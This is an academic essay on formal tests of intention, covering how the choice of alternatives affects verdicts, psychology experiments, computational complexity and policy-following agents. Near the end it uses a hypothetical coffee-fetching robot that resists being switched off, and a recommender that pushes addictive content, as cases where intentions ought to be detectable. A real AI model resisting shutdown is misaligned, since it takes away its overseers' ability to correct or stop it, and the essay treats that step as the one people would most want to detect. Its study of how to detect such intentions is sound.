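In many cases, the choice of alternatives doesn't change the answer. Bob intended to get the insurance money whether we compare burning the garage with leaving it alone, with selling it, or with both. Norcross similarly argues that if he poked someone in the eye with a sharp stick, it would be true in almost any conversation to say he harmed that person. The choice matters when reasonable sets of alternatives give different answers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for praise needs a yes or no about intention, so someone has to choose a set, but other people can see and challenge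 that choice.

### Is the test circular?

Another objection is that including the moral choice makes the reasoning circular. We use moral norms to choose the reference set, the set helps determine what the agent intended, and we then use that intention to judge the agent morally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper includes both parts of this circle, since its measure of praise depends on intention.

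Suppose George is a child and Tom and Jim are old men. People who think the man ought to save the child have no reason to add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, so they conclude that he intended only to save George. People who think he ought to save the greater number add that rescue and conclude that he also intended to spare his shoes. The two groups know the same facts about the man but disagree about his motives because they disagree about morality.

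The best reply separates the moral judgment of which rescue is better from the moral judgment of how much praise the man deserves. We can decide which rescue is better by looking at who lives and who dies, without knowing why anyone would carry it out. We can then use this decision to choose the reference set, use the set to work out what the man intended, and use his intention to decide how much praise he deserves, so no step depends on a later one.

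This works only if the norms we start with don't depend on intentions. Under the doctrine of double effect, whether an action is permissible can depend on what the agent intends by it. If we included only permissible actions in the reference set, we would first have to know what the agent would have intended by each of them. To determine that, we would need a reference set for each action, which might include the action we started with. With only two possible actions this problem can't arise, because the reference set for one is always the other. With three or more, it is safer to rely on norms about outcomes and duties.

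The reply removes the circularity, but the two groups still disagree about the man's motives. Halpern and Hitchcock face a similar complaint, that norms would make causation subjective and dependent on values. They answer that the equations in a causal model are objective once we have chosen suitable variables, and that judgments about what caused a particular event have a more specialised purpose. They cite Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that such judgments help us identify what to correct. If so, it is reasonable for norms to influence them.

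This answer is less convincing for intention. We normally think of an intention as a fact about the agent's mind, which shouldn't depend on the values of whoever is judging him. But part of the answer still applies. The man's utilities and beliefs are the same whichever group is right about morality. Both groups can agree that he saved George rather than Tom and Jim partly to spare his shoes, and disagree only about whether that comparison is relevant. If we state the reference set with every verdict, norms affect which comparisons we make but not their results. Norms do affect the unqualified claim that he intended to spare his shoes, and juries have to decide claims of that kind.

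### The choice of variables

Even if everyone agreed on the reference set, the verdict could still depend on the model. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the only alternative to pulling the lever is not pulling it. Suppose that saving the five people is worth 50 to the agent and the death of the one is worth −10, so pulling the lever is worth 40 and not pulling it is worth 0. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, fixing only the death makes not pulling worth −10. That is still worse than pulling, so the agent doesn't intend the death. If the model has a single variable for the death, and the death stops the trolley, fixing it also saves the five. Not pulling is then worth 40, the same as pulling, so the agent intends the death.

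Adding a variable can also create an intention. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student can study for an exam at a cost of 1. Studying will get her good grades, and the grades will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying is worth 19. If her grades are fixed, she gets the job as well, and not studying is worth 20. If only the job is fixed, not studying is worth 10. She therefore intends to get good grades but not to get the job, although she wants both equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the 10 comes from this feeling rather than from the grades themselves, not studying is worth 20 when both the feeling and the job are fixed, but only 10 when just one of them is. The two are then a minimal pair that makes not studying better than studying, so she now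 intends to get the job.

This repair is at least as ad hoc as choosing a reference set. The test also depends heavily on the variables, but the choice of alternatives is a particular worry, partly because we have better ways to criticise a choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock note that some choices of variables don't yield well-defined equations, which counts against those choices. When the equations are well defined, we can in principle test them by intervening and seeing what happens. But no such experiment could show that the man should have compared his job with unemployment rather than with the job his parents preferred.

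The two choices also overlap, because the agent's action is a variable and whoever builds the model has to decide which values it can take. Beckers and colleagues discuss Veronica, who pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and accidentally breaks her arm. If Veronica's only options in the model are to leave Betty in the water or to pull her out and break her arm, the rescue does Betty no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, whether the actual rescue harms Betty depends on the default. A lawyer who can't put a convenient action into the reference set might try to add it to the model, or to leave an inconvenient one out. The requirement that the agent could have performed an action and knew this therefore has to apply when we build the model, before anyone chooses a reference set.

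## Do people judge intention by comparing with a default?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that people often compare what someone did with doing nothing, or with what everyone expected. If they do, that is a reason to prefer a small reference set, because the test is meant to capture the ordinary idea of doing one thing in order to achieve another. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the 2015 version of the test.

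### Removing an effect and planning again

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent a decision as a diagram of the agent's choices, the resulting states of the world and the value of those states to the agent. They find the plan with the highest expected utility, then remove some effects from the diagram and find the best plan again. The agent intended those effects if removing all of them changes the best plan but removing only some of them does not.

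In the standard trolley case, Hank can throw a switch to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. Saving the five is worth 5 to him and the death of the one is worth −1. If we remove the one person's death, throwing the switch is still the best plan, so the death is a side effect. If we remove the fate of the five, Hank does better by leaving the switch alone, so he throws it in order to save them.

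This method compares the agent's plan with every other plan. The default matters only for breaking ties, because departing from it slightly lowers the agent's utility. In the loop version of the case, nothing stops the trolley without the hit, so the five die whatever Hank does. Hank's only reason to leave the switch alone is then to avoid that small loss of utility. This is enough to make leaving it alone the best plan, so Hank intends the hit.

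The small cost doesn't help with Daniel, who chose program 1 (5 schools and 4 clinics) over program 2 (2 schools and 5 clinics). If we remove the schools, program 1 is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and program 2 is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The best plan changes, so the model implies that Daniel intends to support schools. If we remove the clinics, program 1 is worth 5 − 1 = 4, program 2 is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Program 1 is still best, so the model implies that he doesn't intend to support clinics. The small cost applies equally to both programs because both depart from the default. With the clinics removed, doing nothing would be the best plan only if that cost were more than 4, which isn't small when program 1 is worth only 8.

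### Eleven trolley layouts

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model on 100 people recruited online. Each participant read about 11 layouts with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. The published results cover only the stories in which Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order *not* to kill those on the main track. They also judged whether Hank believed that all lives matter equally or that only loved ones matter.

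The stories didn't say how much Hank valued each person, so the model infers this from what he did. It draws a set of values for him at random, works out the best plan for someone with those values, and keeps the draw only if that plan is to throw the switch. The model's estimate of the probability that Hank intended a death is the proportion of the remaining draws in which he intends one.

In every layout, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

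This is good evidence that people infer purposes by working out what would have made an action worth doing. But Hank had only two options in each layout, so throwing the switch can only be compared with leaving it alone. Comparing with the default is then the same calculation as comparing with every alternative, so even a perfect correlation could not show which comparison people make.

Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, reported results from 202 participants for the same layouts, including stories in which Hank leaves the switch alone. In every layout, participants judged leaving it alone more permissible than throwing it. Across the thesis's three studies, participants were also more likely to infer an intention from an action than from an omission. This suggests that people treat inaction as special, but with only two options, the choice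 of reference set can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that getting involved takes a little effort, so someone who throws a switch must have had a reason that outweighed the effort, while someone who does nothing may just be avoiding it.

A layout with two switches comes closer to a real test. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and an empty siding branches off the side track. Throwing the first switch saves the one but endangers the five, and throwing the second then saves the five. The 2015 model implies that someone who plans to throw both switches intends to save the one and the five. But if we compare the whole plan only with doing nothing, she intends to save only the one, because the five were safe to begin with.

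Kleiman-Weiner used this layout in his second study, on plans carried out under uncertainty. We could ask people whether she acted in order to save the five, but a "yes" would be ambiguous, because they might be thinking only of the second switch. Once the trolley is on the side track, doing nothing kills the five, so comparing that step with doing nothing also implies that she throws the second switch to save them.

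### Which alternatives people take seriously

Other psychologists have studied which possibilities people consider at all. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

This helps to explain why people don't consider arson as an alternative when a woman makes tea, since burning her house down is neither likely nor valuable. It also somewhat supports including the moral choice in the reference set. But it doesn't show that people compare only with doing nothing, and it gives no reason to ignore program 2, which is sensible for a philanthropist to support.

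Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, tested whether making people think about an alternative is enough. They told 250 participants about Martin, a college football player who failed a chemistry class. Half wrote about what would have happened if the professor had given clearer lectures and held extra office hours. The others wrote about what would have happened if the professor had raised only Martin's grades.

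Participants who wrote about better teaching agreed more strongly that the professor was partly to blame for causing the failure, averaging 2.36 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.50 for those who wrote about changing the grades. Yet those who wrote about changing the grades were more likely to mention that Martin would then have passed (102 of 132, compared with 69 of 118). Participants had considered both alternatives, but they seem to have given more weight to the one that the professor ought to have taken. If intention works the same way, a lawyer can't make a jury treat an outrageous alternative as relevant just by mentioning it. This experiment was about causation, though, so that is only a guess.

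### The chairman and the environment

The same researchers also studied intention, using a well-known story by Joshua Knobe. A company chairman approves a new program to increase profits. He knows that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all. In a second version, the program will help the environment, and he is just as indifferent. The study's 401 participants rated how much they agreed that he affected the environment intentionally. The average rating was 6.00 out of 7 when the program harmed the environment and 1.87 when it helped.

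Participants also rated the fact that the chairman could have wanted to avoid the side effect as more relevant when the effect was harmful (5.54) than when it was helpful (3.41). In a statistical analysis, the data fitted the idea that morality changes which alternatives seem relevant, which in turn changes judgments of intention. But the data also fitted the reverse order, in which people first decide that the harm was intentional and then find the alternative relevant.

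So the researchers ran another experiment, with 228 participants and a morally neutral side effect, a shift towards slightly older customers. Participants who imagined that the chairman had wanted to avoid the shift averaged 3.47 when rating whether he caused it intentionally, and those who imagined that he had wanted it averaged 2.83. This is better evidence that alternatives affect the judgment, but the effect is small, and on average both groups leaned towards calling the shift unintentional.

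In both experiments, the alternatives were attitudes the chairman could have had, whereas a reference set contains actions, such as rejecting the program or choosing a cleaner one. We therefore can't use the results to decide which actions to put in a reference set.

The participants' ratings also concern a different sense of intention. The harm is worth nothing to the chairman, so Definition 4.4 doesn't count it as intended, whichever reference set is used. The high ratings don't refute this, because few people would say that he started the program *in order to* harm the environment. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) mentions Nichols and Ulatowski's suggestion that "intentionally" sometimes means that the person had a motive and sometimes that the person knew what would happen. It also describes Machery's finding that people say a customer intentionally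 pays an extra dollar for a larger drink, though paying more wasn't the customer's goal.

Quillien and German propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. We expect a chairman to care about the environment, so we imagine that he did. He would then have rejected the harmful program but still approved the helpful one. On a nine-point scale, 198 participants agreed more strongly that the chairman's indifference caused the harm (7.23) than that it caused the help (4.42). The ratings for "intentionally" were 7.26 for the harm and 3.06 for the help. If this theory is right, everyday judgments of intention already depend on moral expectations, so the worry about circularity applies to them as well as to the formal test.

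### Two votes

Many theories imply that breaking a norm makes an action seem more intentional. Quillien and German tested a case where their theory predicts that it can also make an action seem less intentional. Mr. A and Mr. B vote on whether a professor should get new computers. Mr. A almost always votes yes and Mr. B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. In one version the request needs both votes, and in the other it needs only one. Just over 130 participants rated, on a seven-point scale, the extent to which each man intentionally gave the professor the computers.

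| Votes needed | Mr. A, who voted as usual | Mr. B, who broke his habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One | 5.39 | 4.83 |

Quillien and German explain this by proposing that people mostly imagine each man voting as he usually does. If the request needs both votes, Mr. B's vote decides the outcome because people already expect Mr. A's support. If one vote is enough, Mr. A's vote decides it and Mr. B's adds nothing.

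To apply Definition 4.4 to these votes, suppose both men want the professor to get the computers, neither loses anything by voting, and each is certain that the other will vote as usual. When the request needs both votes, Mr. B intends to affect whether she gets them, but Mr. A doesn't, because he thinks his vote is useless. When one vote is enough, only Mr. A does. The test matches the direction of both differences in the table, although it gives a yes or no where the ratings differ by only about half a point. If each man has even a slight doubt about the other's vote, the test implies that both intend the outcome in both versions.

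In this calculation the reference set for voting yes is voting no, whatever the man's habits. A rule that compares each vote only with the man's usual vote fits participants' ratings much worse. Mr. A cast his usual vote, so his reference set would be empty and the rule would imply that he intended nothing. But participants' ratings for him were well above the middle of the scale in both versions. People apparently still see a purpose when someone does what everyone expects, so they can't be using the default as their only comparison.

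### One gumball machine or two

Some experiments have varied the number of options. *Probability and intentional action* (Ericson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, with 1,410 participants in total, about a girl who wants a certain kind of gumball. When she had only one machine, people were lukewarm about saying she got the gumball intentionally, even if the machine's odds were good. They agreed more strongly when she chose a machine with good odds over one with poor odds.

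Definition 4.4 leads to the same conclusion in both cases. Suppose the gumball is worth 1 to her and the good machine has a 90% chance of dispensing it, so using it is worth 0.9. With the result fixed, walking away is also worth 0.9, so she intends to affect whether she gets the gumball. A second machine with a 10% chance is worth 0.1, or 0.9 with the result fixed, so including it doesn't change the conclusion. But it did change people's ratings, which is hard to explain if they compared her choice only with walking away.

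More recently, Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, explained the result by considering what would have happened if the girl had wanted the other kind of gumball. With two machines, she would have used the other machine and probably got the kind she wanted, whereas with one machine she would probably have got the same gumball as before. On this account, the rejected option matters because it makes the outcome depend more on what she wanted.

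Quillien also discusses a case where people's judgments differ from the formal test. Joan wants to kill Bill. She can pull a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, and only box eight contains poison. She pulls it, box eight opens and Bill dies. People tend to say that she intentionally killed Bill but not that she intentionally opened box eight. Definition 4.4 implies that she intended to affect both, since she would not have needed to pull the lever if box eight were going to open in the same circumstances anyway. Changing the reference set can't remove this disagreement, because her only alternative is to leave the lever alone.

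### An experiment with three options

A better experiment would give the agent at least three options and use cases where the rival rules give different answers. Three of the earlier examples would be enough to distinguish four rules. In the table, "pooled" means comparing with the best of all the alternatives at once, and "collected" means comparing with each alternative separately and combining the results. The last column assumes that society values schools and clinics equally, so that program 1 is itself the moral choice.

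| Question | Doing nothing only | All actions, pooled | All actions, collected | Default and moral choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Daniel choose program 1 partly to support clinics? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the man save George partly to keep his shoes clean? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the woman make tea partly to keep her house standing? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each column has a different pattern of answers. The experimenters could also vary a single option. If program 2 supported 3 clinics instead of 5, the pooled rule's answer about Daniel would change from no to yes, while the other three rules would still give yes. A control group could read the same stories with doing nothing as the only alternative.

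The wording of the questions would matter. "Partly to support clinics" refers to Daniel's purpose, whereas people might answer yes to "Did he intentionally support clinics?" simply because he knew the program included them.

Participants would also need to know exactly what each agent values. Otherwise, an extra option could change their answers by changing what they think the agent values. Someone who sees Daniel turn down a program with more clinics might conclude that he doesn't care much about clinics, and so deny that he meant to support them. That answer would match the pooled rule even if the participant had compared program 1 only with doing nothing.

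## How much computation does a smaller set of alternatives save?

We can work through Daniel's choice by hand, but an agent may have thousands of possible actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give this as one reason to compare with fewer actions. We can judge how strong this reason is by counting the calculations that Definition 4.4 requires.

### Counting the evaluations

The simplest method checks every set of effects. For each set, it calculates the agent's utility for every action in the reference set and every possible situation, with those effects fixed. It then uses the expected utilities to determine whether the set of effects is sufficient.

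Suppose a model has 10 effects, 1,000 alternatives and 50 situations. The 10 effects form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, counting the empty one, so the method evaluates 1,024 × 1,000 × 50 = 51.2 million utilities. If doing nothing is the only alternative, it evaluates 51,200. If we also ignore sets of more than three effects, only 176 sets remain, and the number falls to 8,800.

| Effects | All sets, 1,000 alternatives | All sets, one alternative | Up to three effects, 1,000 alternatives | Up to three effects, one alternative |
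|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2 million | 51,200 | 8.8 million | 8,800 |
| 20 | 52.4 billion | 52.4 million | 67.6 million | 67,550 |
| 30 | 53.7 trillion | 53.7 billion | 226.3 million | 226,300 |

Comparing with one alternative instead of 1,000 always divides the computation by 1,000. But each extra effect doubles the number of sets, so ten more effects cancel the saving. At a million utilities per second, the model with 30 effects would take about 15 hours with one alternative. Keeping all 1,000 alternatives but limiting the sets to three effects would take less than four minutes.

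We then have to find which sufficient sets are minimal. Lonc and Truszczyński describe a similar task in logic in *Computing minimal models, stable models and answer sets*. Comparing each set with all its subsets takes 3ⁿ comparisons for n effects, or 59,049 for 10 effects. If we start with the smallest sets and store the results, we only need to compare each set with its subsets that have one fewer effect, which takes 5,120 comparisons for 10 effects. The number of alternatives doesn't affect the amount of computation at this stage.

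### Easy and hard questions

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to illustrate faster growth. Some ingredients taste good separately but terrible together, so finding the best salad may mean considering every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining one per second would take about 34 years.

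Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that deciding whether an agent intended an *action*, by Definition 4.1, takes polynomial time. The test only compares the actions' expected utilities and doesn't involve sets of effects, so 1,001 actions and 50 situations require 50,050 evaluations.

They conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an *outcome* is much harder, specifically that it is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level, NP, contains questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes a quick check?" *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ* (Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) describes second-level questions as having the form "is there an *x* such that, for all *y*, a quick check succeeds?" In the test for intention, *x* is a set of effects that includes the one in question, and *y* is any smaller set inside it. We want *x*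 to be sufficient and every *y* to be insufficient.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

No published work seems to have settled the conjecture, but we can derive it from a known result in logic. Suppose an agent can press a button to turn on a row of lights or leave them all off. Pressing the button is worth 1. Not pressing it is worth 1 if the lights that are on satisfy some logical formula, such as "light 1, or both light 2 and light 3", and 0 otherwise. If we fix some lights as on and the agent doesn't press the button, exactly those lights are on. A set of lights is therefore sufficient if it satisfies the formula,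 and the agent intends to turn on a given light if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

*QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) discusses circumscription, which in a simple form is the problem of deciding whether a given statement is false in every minimal solution to a formula. This is the question about the light with "yes" and "no" swapped. Circumscription is complete for the class of Σ₂ᴾ questions with their answers swapped, so the test for intention is at least as hard as anything in Σ₂ᴾ. The test also belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, because we can check any one set quickly. The conjecture therefore holds, at least when a formula gives the agent's utilities.

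This argument uses only one situation and one alternative. So even if we always compare with doing nothing, the general problem is still as hard as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspected.

The details of a definition can affect the amount of computation more than the number of alternatives does. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that deciding whether a single event caused an outcome is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under an older definition of causation. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) reports that it is only NP-complete under a newer one. Deciding whether an event harmed someone also seems to be easier than testing for intention. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves that this problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that require checking that one NP condition holds and another does not. One reason it is easier is that the suspected event is already known, whereas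 testing for intention also requires searching for a set of effects.

### Reducing the number of effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that usually only a few outcomes affect an agent's utility. If we consider only sets of at most *k* effects, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree *k*. With 30 effects and a limit of three, there are 4,526 sets instead of more than a billion.

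With a limit on set size, the method can miss intentions. Suppose a program would support five causes worth 2 each to Daniel, with an overhead of 1, so it is worth 9. Doing nothing is worth 8 if four of the causes are fixed and 10 if all five are. Only the full set is sufficient, so with a limit of three, Daniel would count as intending nothing. But the limit can't add a false intention, because every subset of a set within the limit is also within it, and the method checks them all.

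We can also leave out some effects without risking error. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. The same holds for Definition 4.4, because fixing any other effect leaves the value of every alternative unchanged. If Bob is indifferent to Alice's car, we can drop it from the model, which halves the number of sets. Dropping three effects divides the number by eight.

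Ward and colleagues' definition requires a much larger search, because it also identifies the situations in which the agent intends each outcome. Fifty situations have about 1.1 quadrillion subsets, and the search has to consider such subsets for every effect. Ward and colleagues say that checking every minimal subset is "infeasible" in practice.

A simple utility function can make the search much shorter. Suppose utility is a sum, the effects don't influence one another, and there is one alternative. Fixing an effect that the agent prefers to what the alternative would produce closes part of the gap in value between the performed action and the alternative. We can derive that such an effect belongs to a minimal set exactly when fixing some combination of the others, possibly none, leaves a gap that fixing this effect would close.

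For example, Daniel's program 1 is worth 8 more than doing nothing. Fixing the schools closes 5 of that gap, and the 4 clinics can close the remaining 3, so he intends to affect the clinics. We can list the totals that the other effects could add up to instead of listing every set of effects. With 30 effects worth whole numbers up to 100, there are at most 3,000 totals above zero, compared with more than a billion sets.

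This shortcut gives a better computational reason to use a single alternative. Each alternative may have a different gap, and an effect may close a different amount of each gap, so with two alternatives we would have to track pairs of totals. There could be up to about 9 million pairs, and each further alternative could multiply the number again. With this method, using fewer alternatives can therefore reduce the work much more than proportionally.

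### Billions of policies

The number of alternatives can also grow very quickly. Suppose a warehouse robot can be in 20 states and has three possible actions in each. A policy specifies an action for every state, so there are 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. With 10 effects and 50 situations, the simplest method would need about 179 trillion evaluations.

Even comparing with doing nothing can involve many alternatives if the agent's plan has several steps. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines a "do no harm" principle that compares a plan with every version in which an empty action replaces one or more of its steps. A ten-step plan has 1,023 such versions.

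However, we don't have to list all the policies to find the best one. Definition 4.4 requires only the highest expected utility for each set of fixed effects, which is an ordinary planning problem. One method works backwards from the end of the task. For each state, it calculates how good each action would be, given the values of the states that might come next, and keeps the best. For the robot, each step back takes at most 20 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 multiplications. A task with 100 steps therefore takes at most 120,000, and repeating the calculation for all 1,024 sets of effects takes up to about 123 million.

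Real systems can be much larger. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated car with three actions and about 120,000 states. They used an ordinary Core i5 computer to find the highest and lowest chances of a collision under any permitted policy. Without their restrictions, the number of possible policies would have about 57,000 digits.

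Planning sometimes takes much more computation. If 20 yes-or-no variables describe the robot's surroundings, there are more than a million states, and each extra variable doubles the number. Stenseke notes that many planning problems are complete for PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and Σ₂ᴾ. To fix an effect, we also have to know what would have happened under the robot's original policy. That may mean tracking pairs of states, with one state for each policy, which makes 400 pairs for the robot. If the outcome depends on something the robot can't see, the planner also has to avoid using that information, which can make the problem much harder.

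Planning also works better with some versions of the test than with others. If we compare with each policy separately and collect the results, finding the best policy isn't enough, because any of the 3.5 billion policies might add an effect to the list. It is also difficult to exclude policies that are at least as good as the agent's own, because that rule depends on the value of a whole policy, and the backward method chooses an action for each state without checking that value.

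Still, where planning is practical, saving computation is a weak reason to compare only with doing nothing. Daniel has two alternatives, and a computer could compare both instantly, but the test gives the wrong verdict about the clinics if it includes program 2.

### Samples and shortlists

When planning takes too much computation, we could compare the action with a random sample of alternatives. This can make the test miss intentions or find extra ones. If the sample leaves out the rescue of Tom and Jim, the test misses the man's concern for his shoes. If it leaves out Daniel's program 2, the test also finds an intention to support clinics, which happens to correct the verdict. If it leaves out an equally good alternative, such as Daniel's second bank, the verdict can change from no intended effects to several.

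A sample is most reliable when many alternatives would lead to the same verdict. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 alternatives would reveal an intention, and any one of them would be enough. A random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of missing all 10, and a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance. If only one alternative would reveal the intention, as with the rescue of Tom and Jim, a sample of 300 would miss it 70% of the time.

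We could also sample situations, since 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million. But we have to use the same sample for the performed action and its alternatives. In the gumball example, using the good machine and walking away with the result fixed are equally good, and estimates of their values from the same sample are exactly equal. If we use different samples, chance will often make walking away look slightly worse, and the test will wrongly imply that she didn't intend to get the gumball.

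A shortlist of alternatives chosen for a reason is usually better than a random sample. It might contain the default action, the moral choice and any alternatives that the agent seriously considered. Stenseke describes a general trade-off between finding the best answer and finding one that is good enough in the time available. Using a shortlist means settling for the second, and the resulting errors depend on who chooses the alternatives and how.

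When we compare with all the alternatives at once, we can drop an alternative if another one is at least as good whichever effects we fix. This can't change the verdict, because it never changes the highest value. If utility is a sum and the effects don't influence one another, we only need to check that the dropped alternative is no better than the other on any effect or cost. For the tea-maker, we can drop arson because it is no better than doing nothing in any respect. We can't drop Daniel's program 2, because it is worth more than doing nothing when no effects are fixed. We can't drop doing nothing either, because it is worth more than program 2 when both the schools and the clinics are fixed.

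## What are the alternatives when the agent follows a policy?

Someone has to list the alternatives before removing the useless ones. The usual starting point is doing nothing, but an agent that follows a policy may not have that option. The recommender algorithm that Ward and colleagues describe, for example, has to show each user a comedy, a drama or addictive content. A robot that can stand still, on the other hand, has many ways of doing less than it did, because it can stand still in every situation or only in some.

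### Effects in particular situations

Definition 6 in Ward and colleagues' paper adapts Definition 4.4 to policies. REF(π) is a set of policies that the agent could have followed instead of its actual policy π. The main change is that we can now guarantee an effect in some situations and not in others. An agent intentionally causes an effect in a given situation if we can select some effects, and some situations for each of them, such that:

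- the selection includes the effect and the situation we are asking about;
- if the selected effects happened in the selected situations just as they do under π, some policy in REF(π) would be at least as good as π;
- no smaller selection of effects or situations would be enough.

Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy who wants enemy submarines to sail into a minefield and signals the minefield's location to them. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. Sometimes the signal fails and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then reach the mines, the spy didn't intentionally cause it, because they would have gone there whatever the spy did.

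The recommender example shows how much the result depends on REF(π). Half of the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. The recommender's policy is to show them all addictive content, which is worth 1 because everyone watches. The table gives the value of four other policies when some users are going to watch anyway. "Mismatching" means showing comedy to drama lovers and drama to comedy lovers.

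| Who will watch anyway | Always comedy | Always drama | Mismatching | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Comedy lovers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drama lovers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the only alternative is always showing comedy. That policy would be as good as the addictive one if drama lovers were guaranteed to watch, and nothing less would make it as good. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes drama lovers to watch, but not comedy lovers, who would have watched the comedies anyway. If the only alternative is always showing drama, the algorithm intentionally causes only comedy lovers to watch. With both alternatives in the set, there are two minimal selections, one for each group, so the algorithm intentionally causes everyone to watch.

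Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion without checking that the selection is minimal. The watching is intentional in a given situation only if some policy in the set would have lost the user there.

Mismatching is the closest the algorithm can come to doing nothing, since nobody watches. If it is the only alternative, we have to guarantee that everyone watches, so the algorithm intentionally causes all of the watching. Inventing a blank screen as the alternative would give the same verdict, but mismatching has the advantage that the algorithm could really do it. It is still an odd standard, because nobody would design a recommender to mismatch.

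### When a harmless policy does just as well

Matching each user's taste is also worth 1, so adding this policy to the reference set means that the algorithm intends nothing if we judge minimality over the whole set. If we judge minimality against one policy at a time, adding it doesn't change the list. Comparing with always showing comedy still puts the drama lovers on the list, and comparing with always showing drama still puts the comedy lovers on it.

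Definition 6 allows either method because its third condition doesn't specify whether a smaller selection must fail for the same policy or for every policy in the set.

Comparing with one policy at a time seems clearly better for the recommender. This method found a false purpose for the woman who made tea, but it is unlikely to do so here because only watching has any value to the algorithm.

This example also has more ties than Ward and colleagues suggest. They list two best policies, matching and always addictive, but by their own rules there are four. The other two are to match the taste of comedy lovers and show addictive content to drama lovers, or the reverse. With two kinds of user and three kinds of content, there are nine policies, so three of the eight alternatives are exactly as good as the one the algorithm follows.

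### Skipping part of a plan

The choice of policies also matters when a plan has several steps. Ward and colleagues give another example, in which a robot fetching coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. They want the definition to count each step as intended, because the robot could skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

We can check this by supposing that the coffee is worth 1, the steps themselves are worth 0, and coffee results only if all three steps succeed. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the two minimal selections are the coffee alone and the three steps together. The robot therefore intends the coffee and all three steps.

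If we add a second alternative, a policy that skips the beans but carries out the other two steps, guaranteeing the beans is enough to make it as good as the robot's own policy. If we judge minimality over both alternatives, the three steps together are no longer minimal. The robot still counts as intending to get the beans and the coffee, but no longer as intending to operate the machine or to resist being switched off.

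This loss is worrying because resisting being switched off is the step that people would most want to detect. Adding two more policies, each skipping one of the other steps, restores the missing intentions, as does comparing with one policy at a time. So if we pool the alternatives, we should either include a policy that skips each step in turn, or not skip any of the steps.

### Changing one decision

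A narrower method changes one decision and leaves the rest of the policy alone. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to situations with several agents. The adapted definition compares a decision with a set of alternative decisions while every agent's policy stays the same.

For the recommender, this method compares showing addictive content with showing comedy or drama. Matching is a rule for making decisions rather than a decision, so it can't be one of the alternatives. If everyone were guaranteed to watch, comedy and drama would be as good as addictive content, so the algorithm intends the watching. The method gives the right answer here because it excludes the policy that caused the tie.

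The definition has trouble with an algorithm that does match users' tastes. Suppose this algorithm shows a comedy to a comedy lover. Read literally, the definition averages over all users, so showing comedy and showing drama are each worth 0.5, and the algorithm intends nothing. We have to take into account the information the algorithm had about this user. Showing comedy is then worth 1 and showing drama 0, so compared with showing drama, the algorithm intends the user to watch.

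Hammond and colleagues do take such information as given in their own example of two robots in a warehouse. Robot two patrols when it sees robot one moving quickly. The researchers compare patrolling with not patrolling and conclude that robot two doesn't intend to obstruct robot one.

Agents' behaviour can change even when their policies stay the same. If robot one slowed down, robot two would stop patrolling. By the paper's calculation, robot one gets a utility of 2 whether it hurries or not, given how robot two would respond. Under the paper's definition, robot one therefore intends nothing by hurrying, although its degree of blameworthiness for breaking an item is 1/3.

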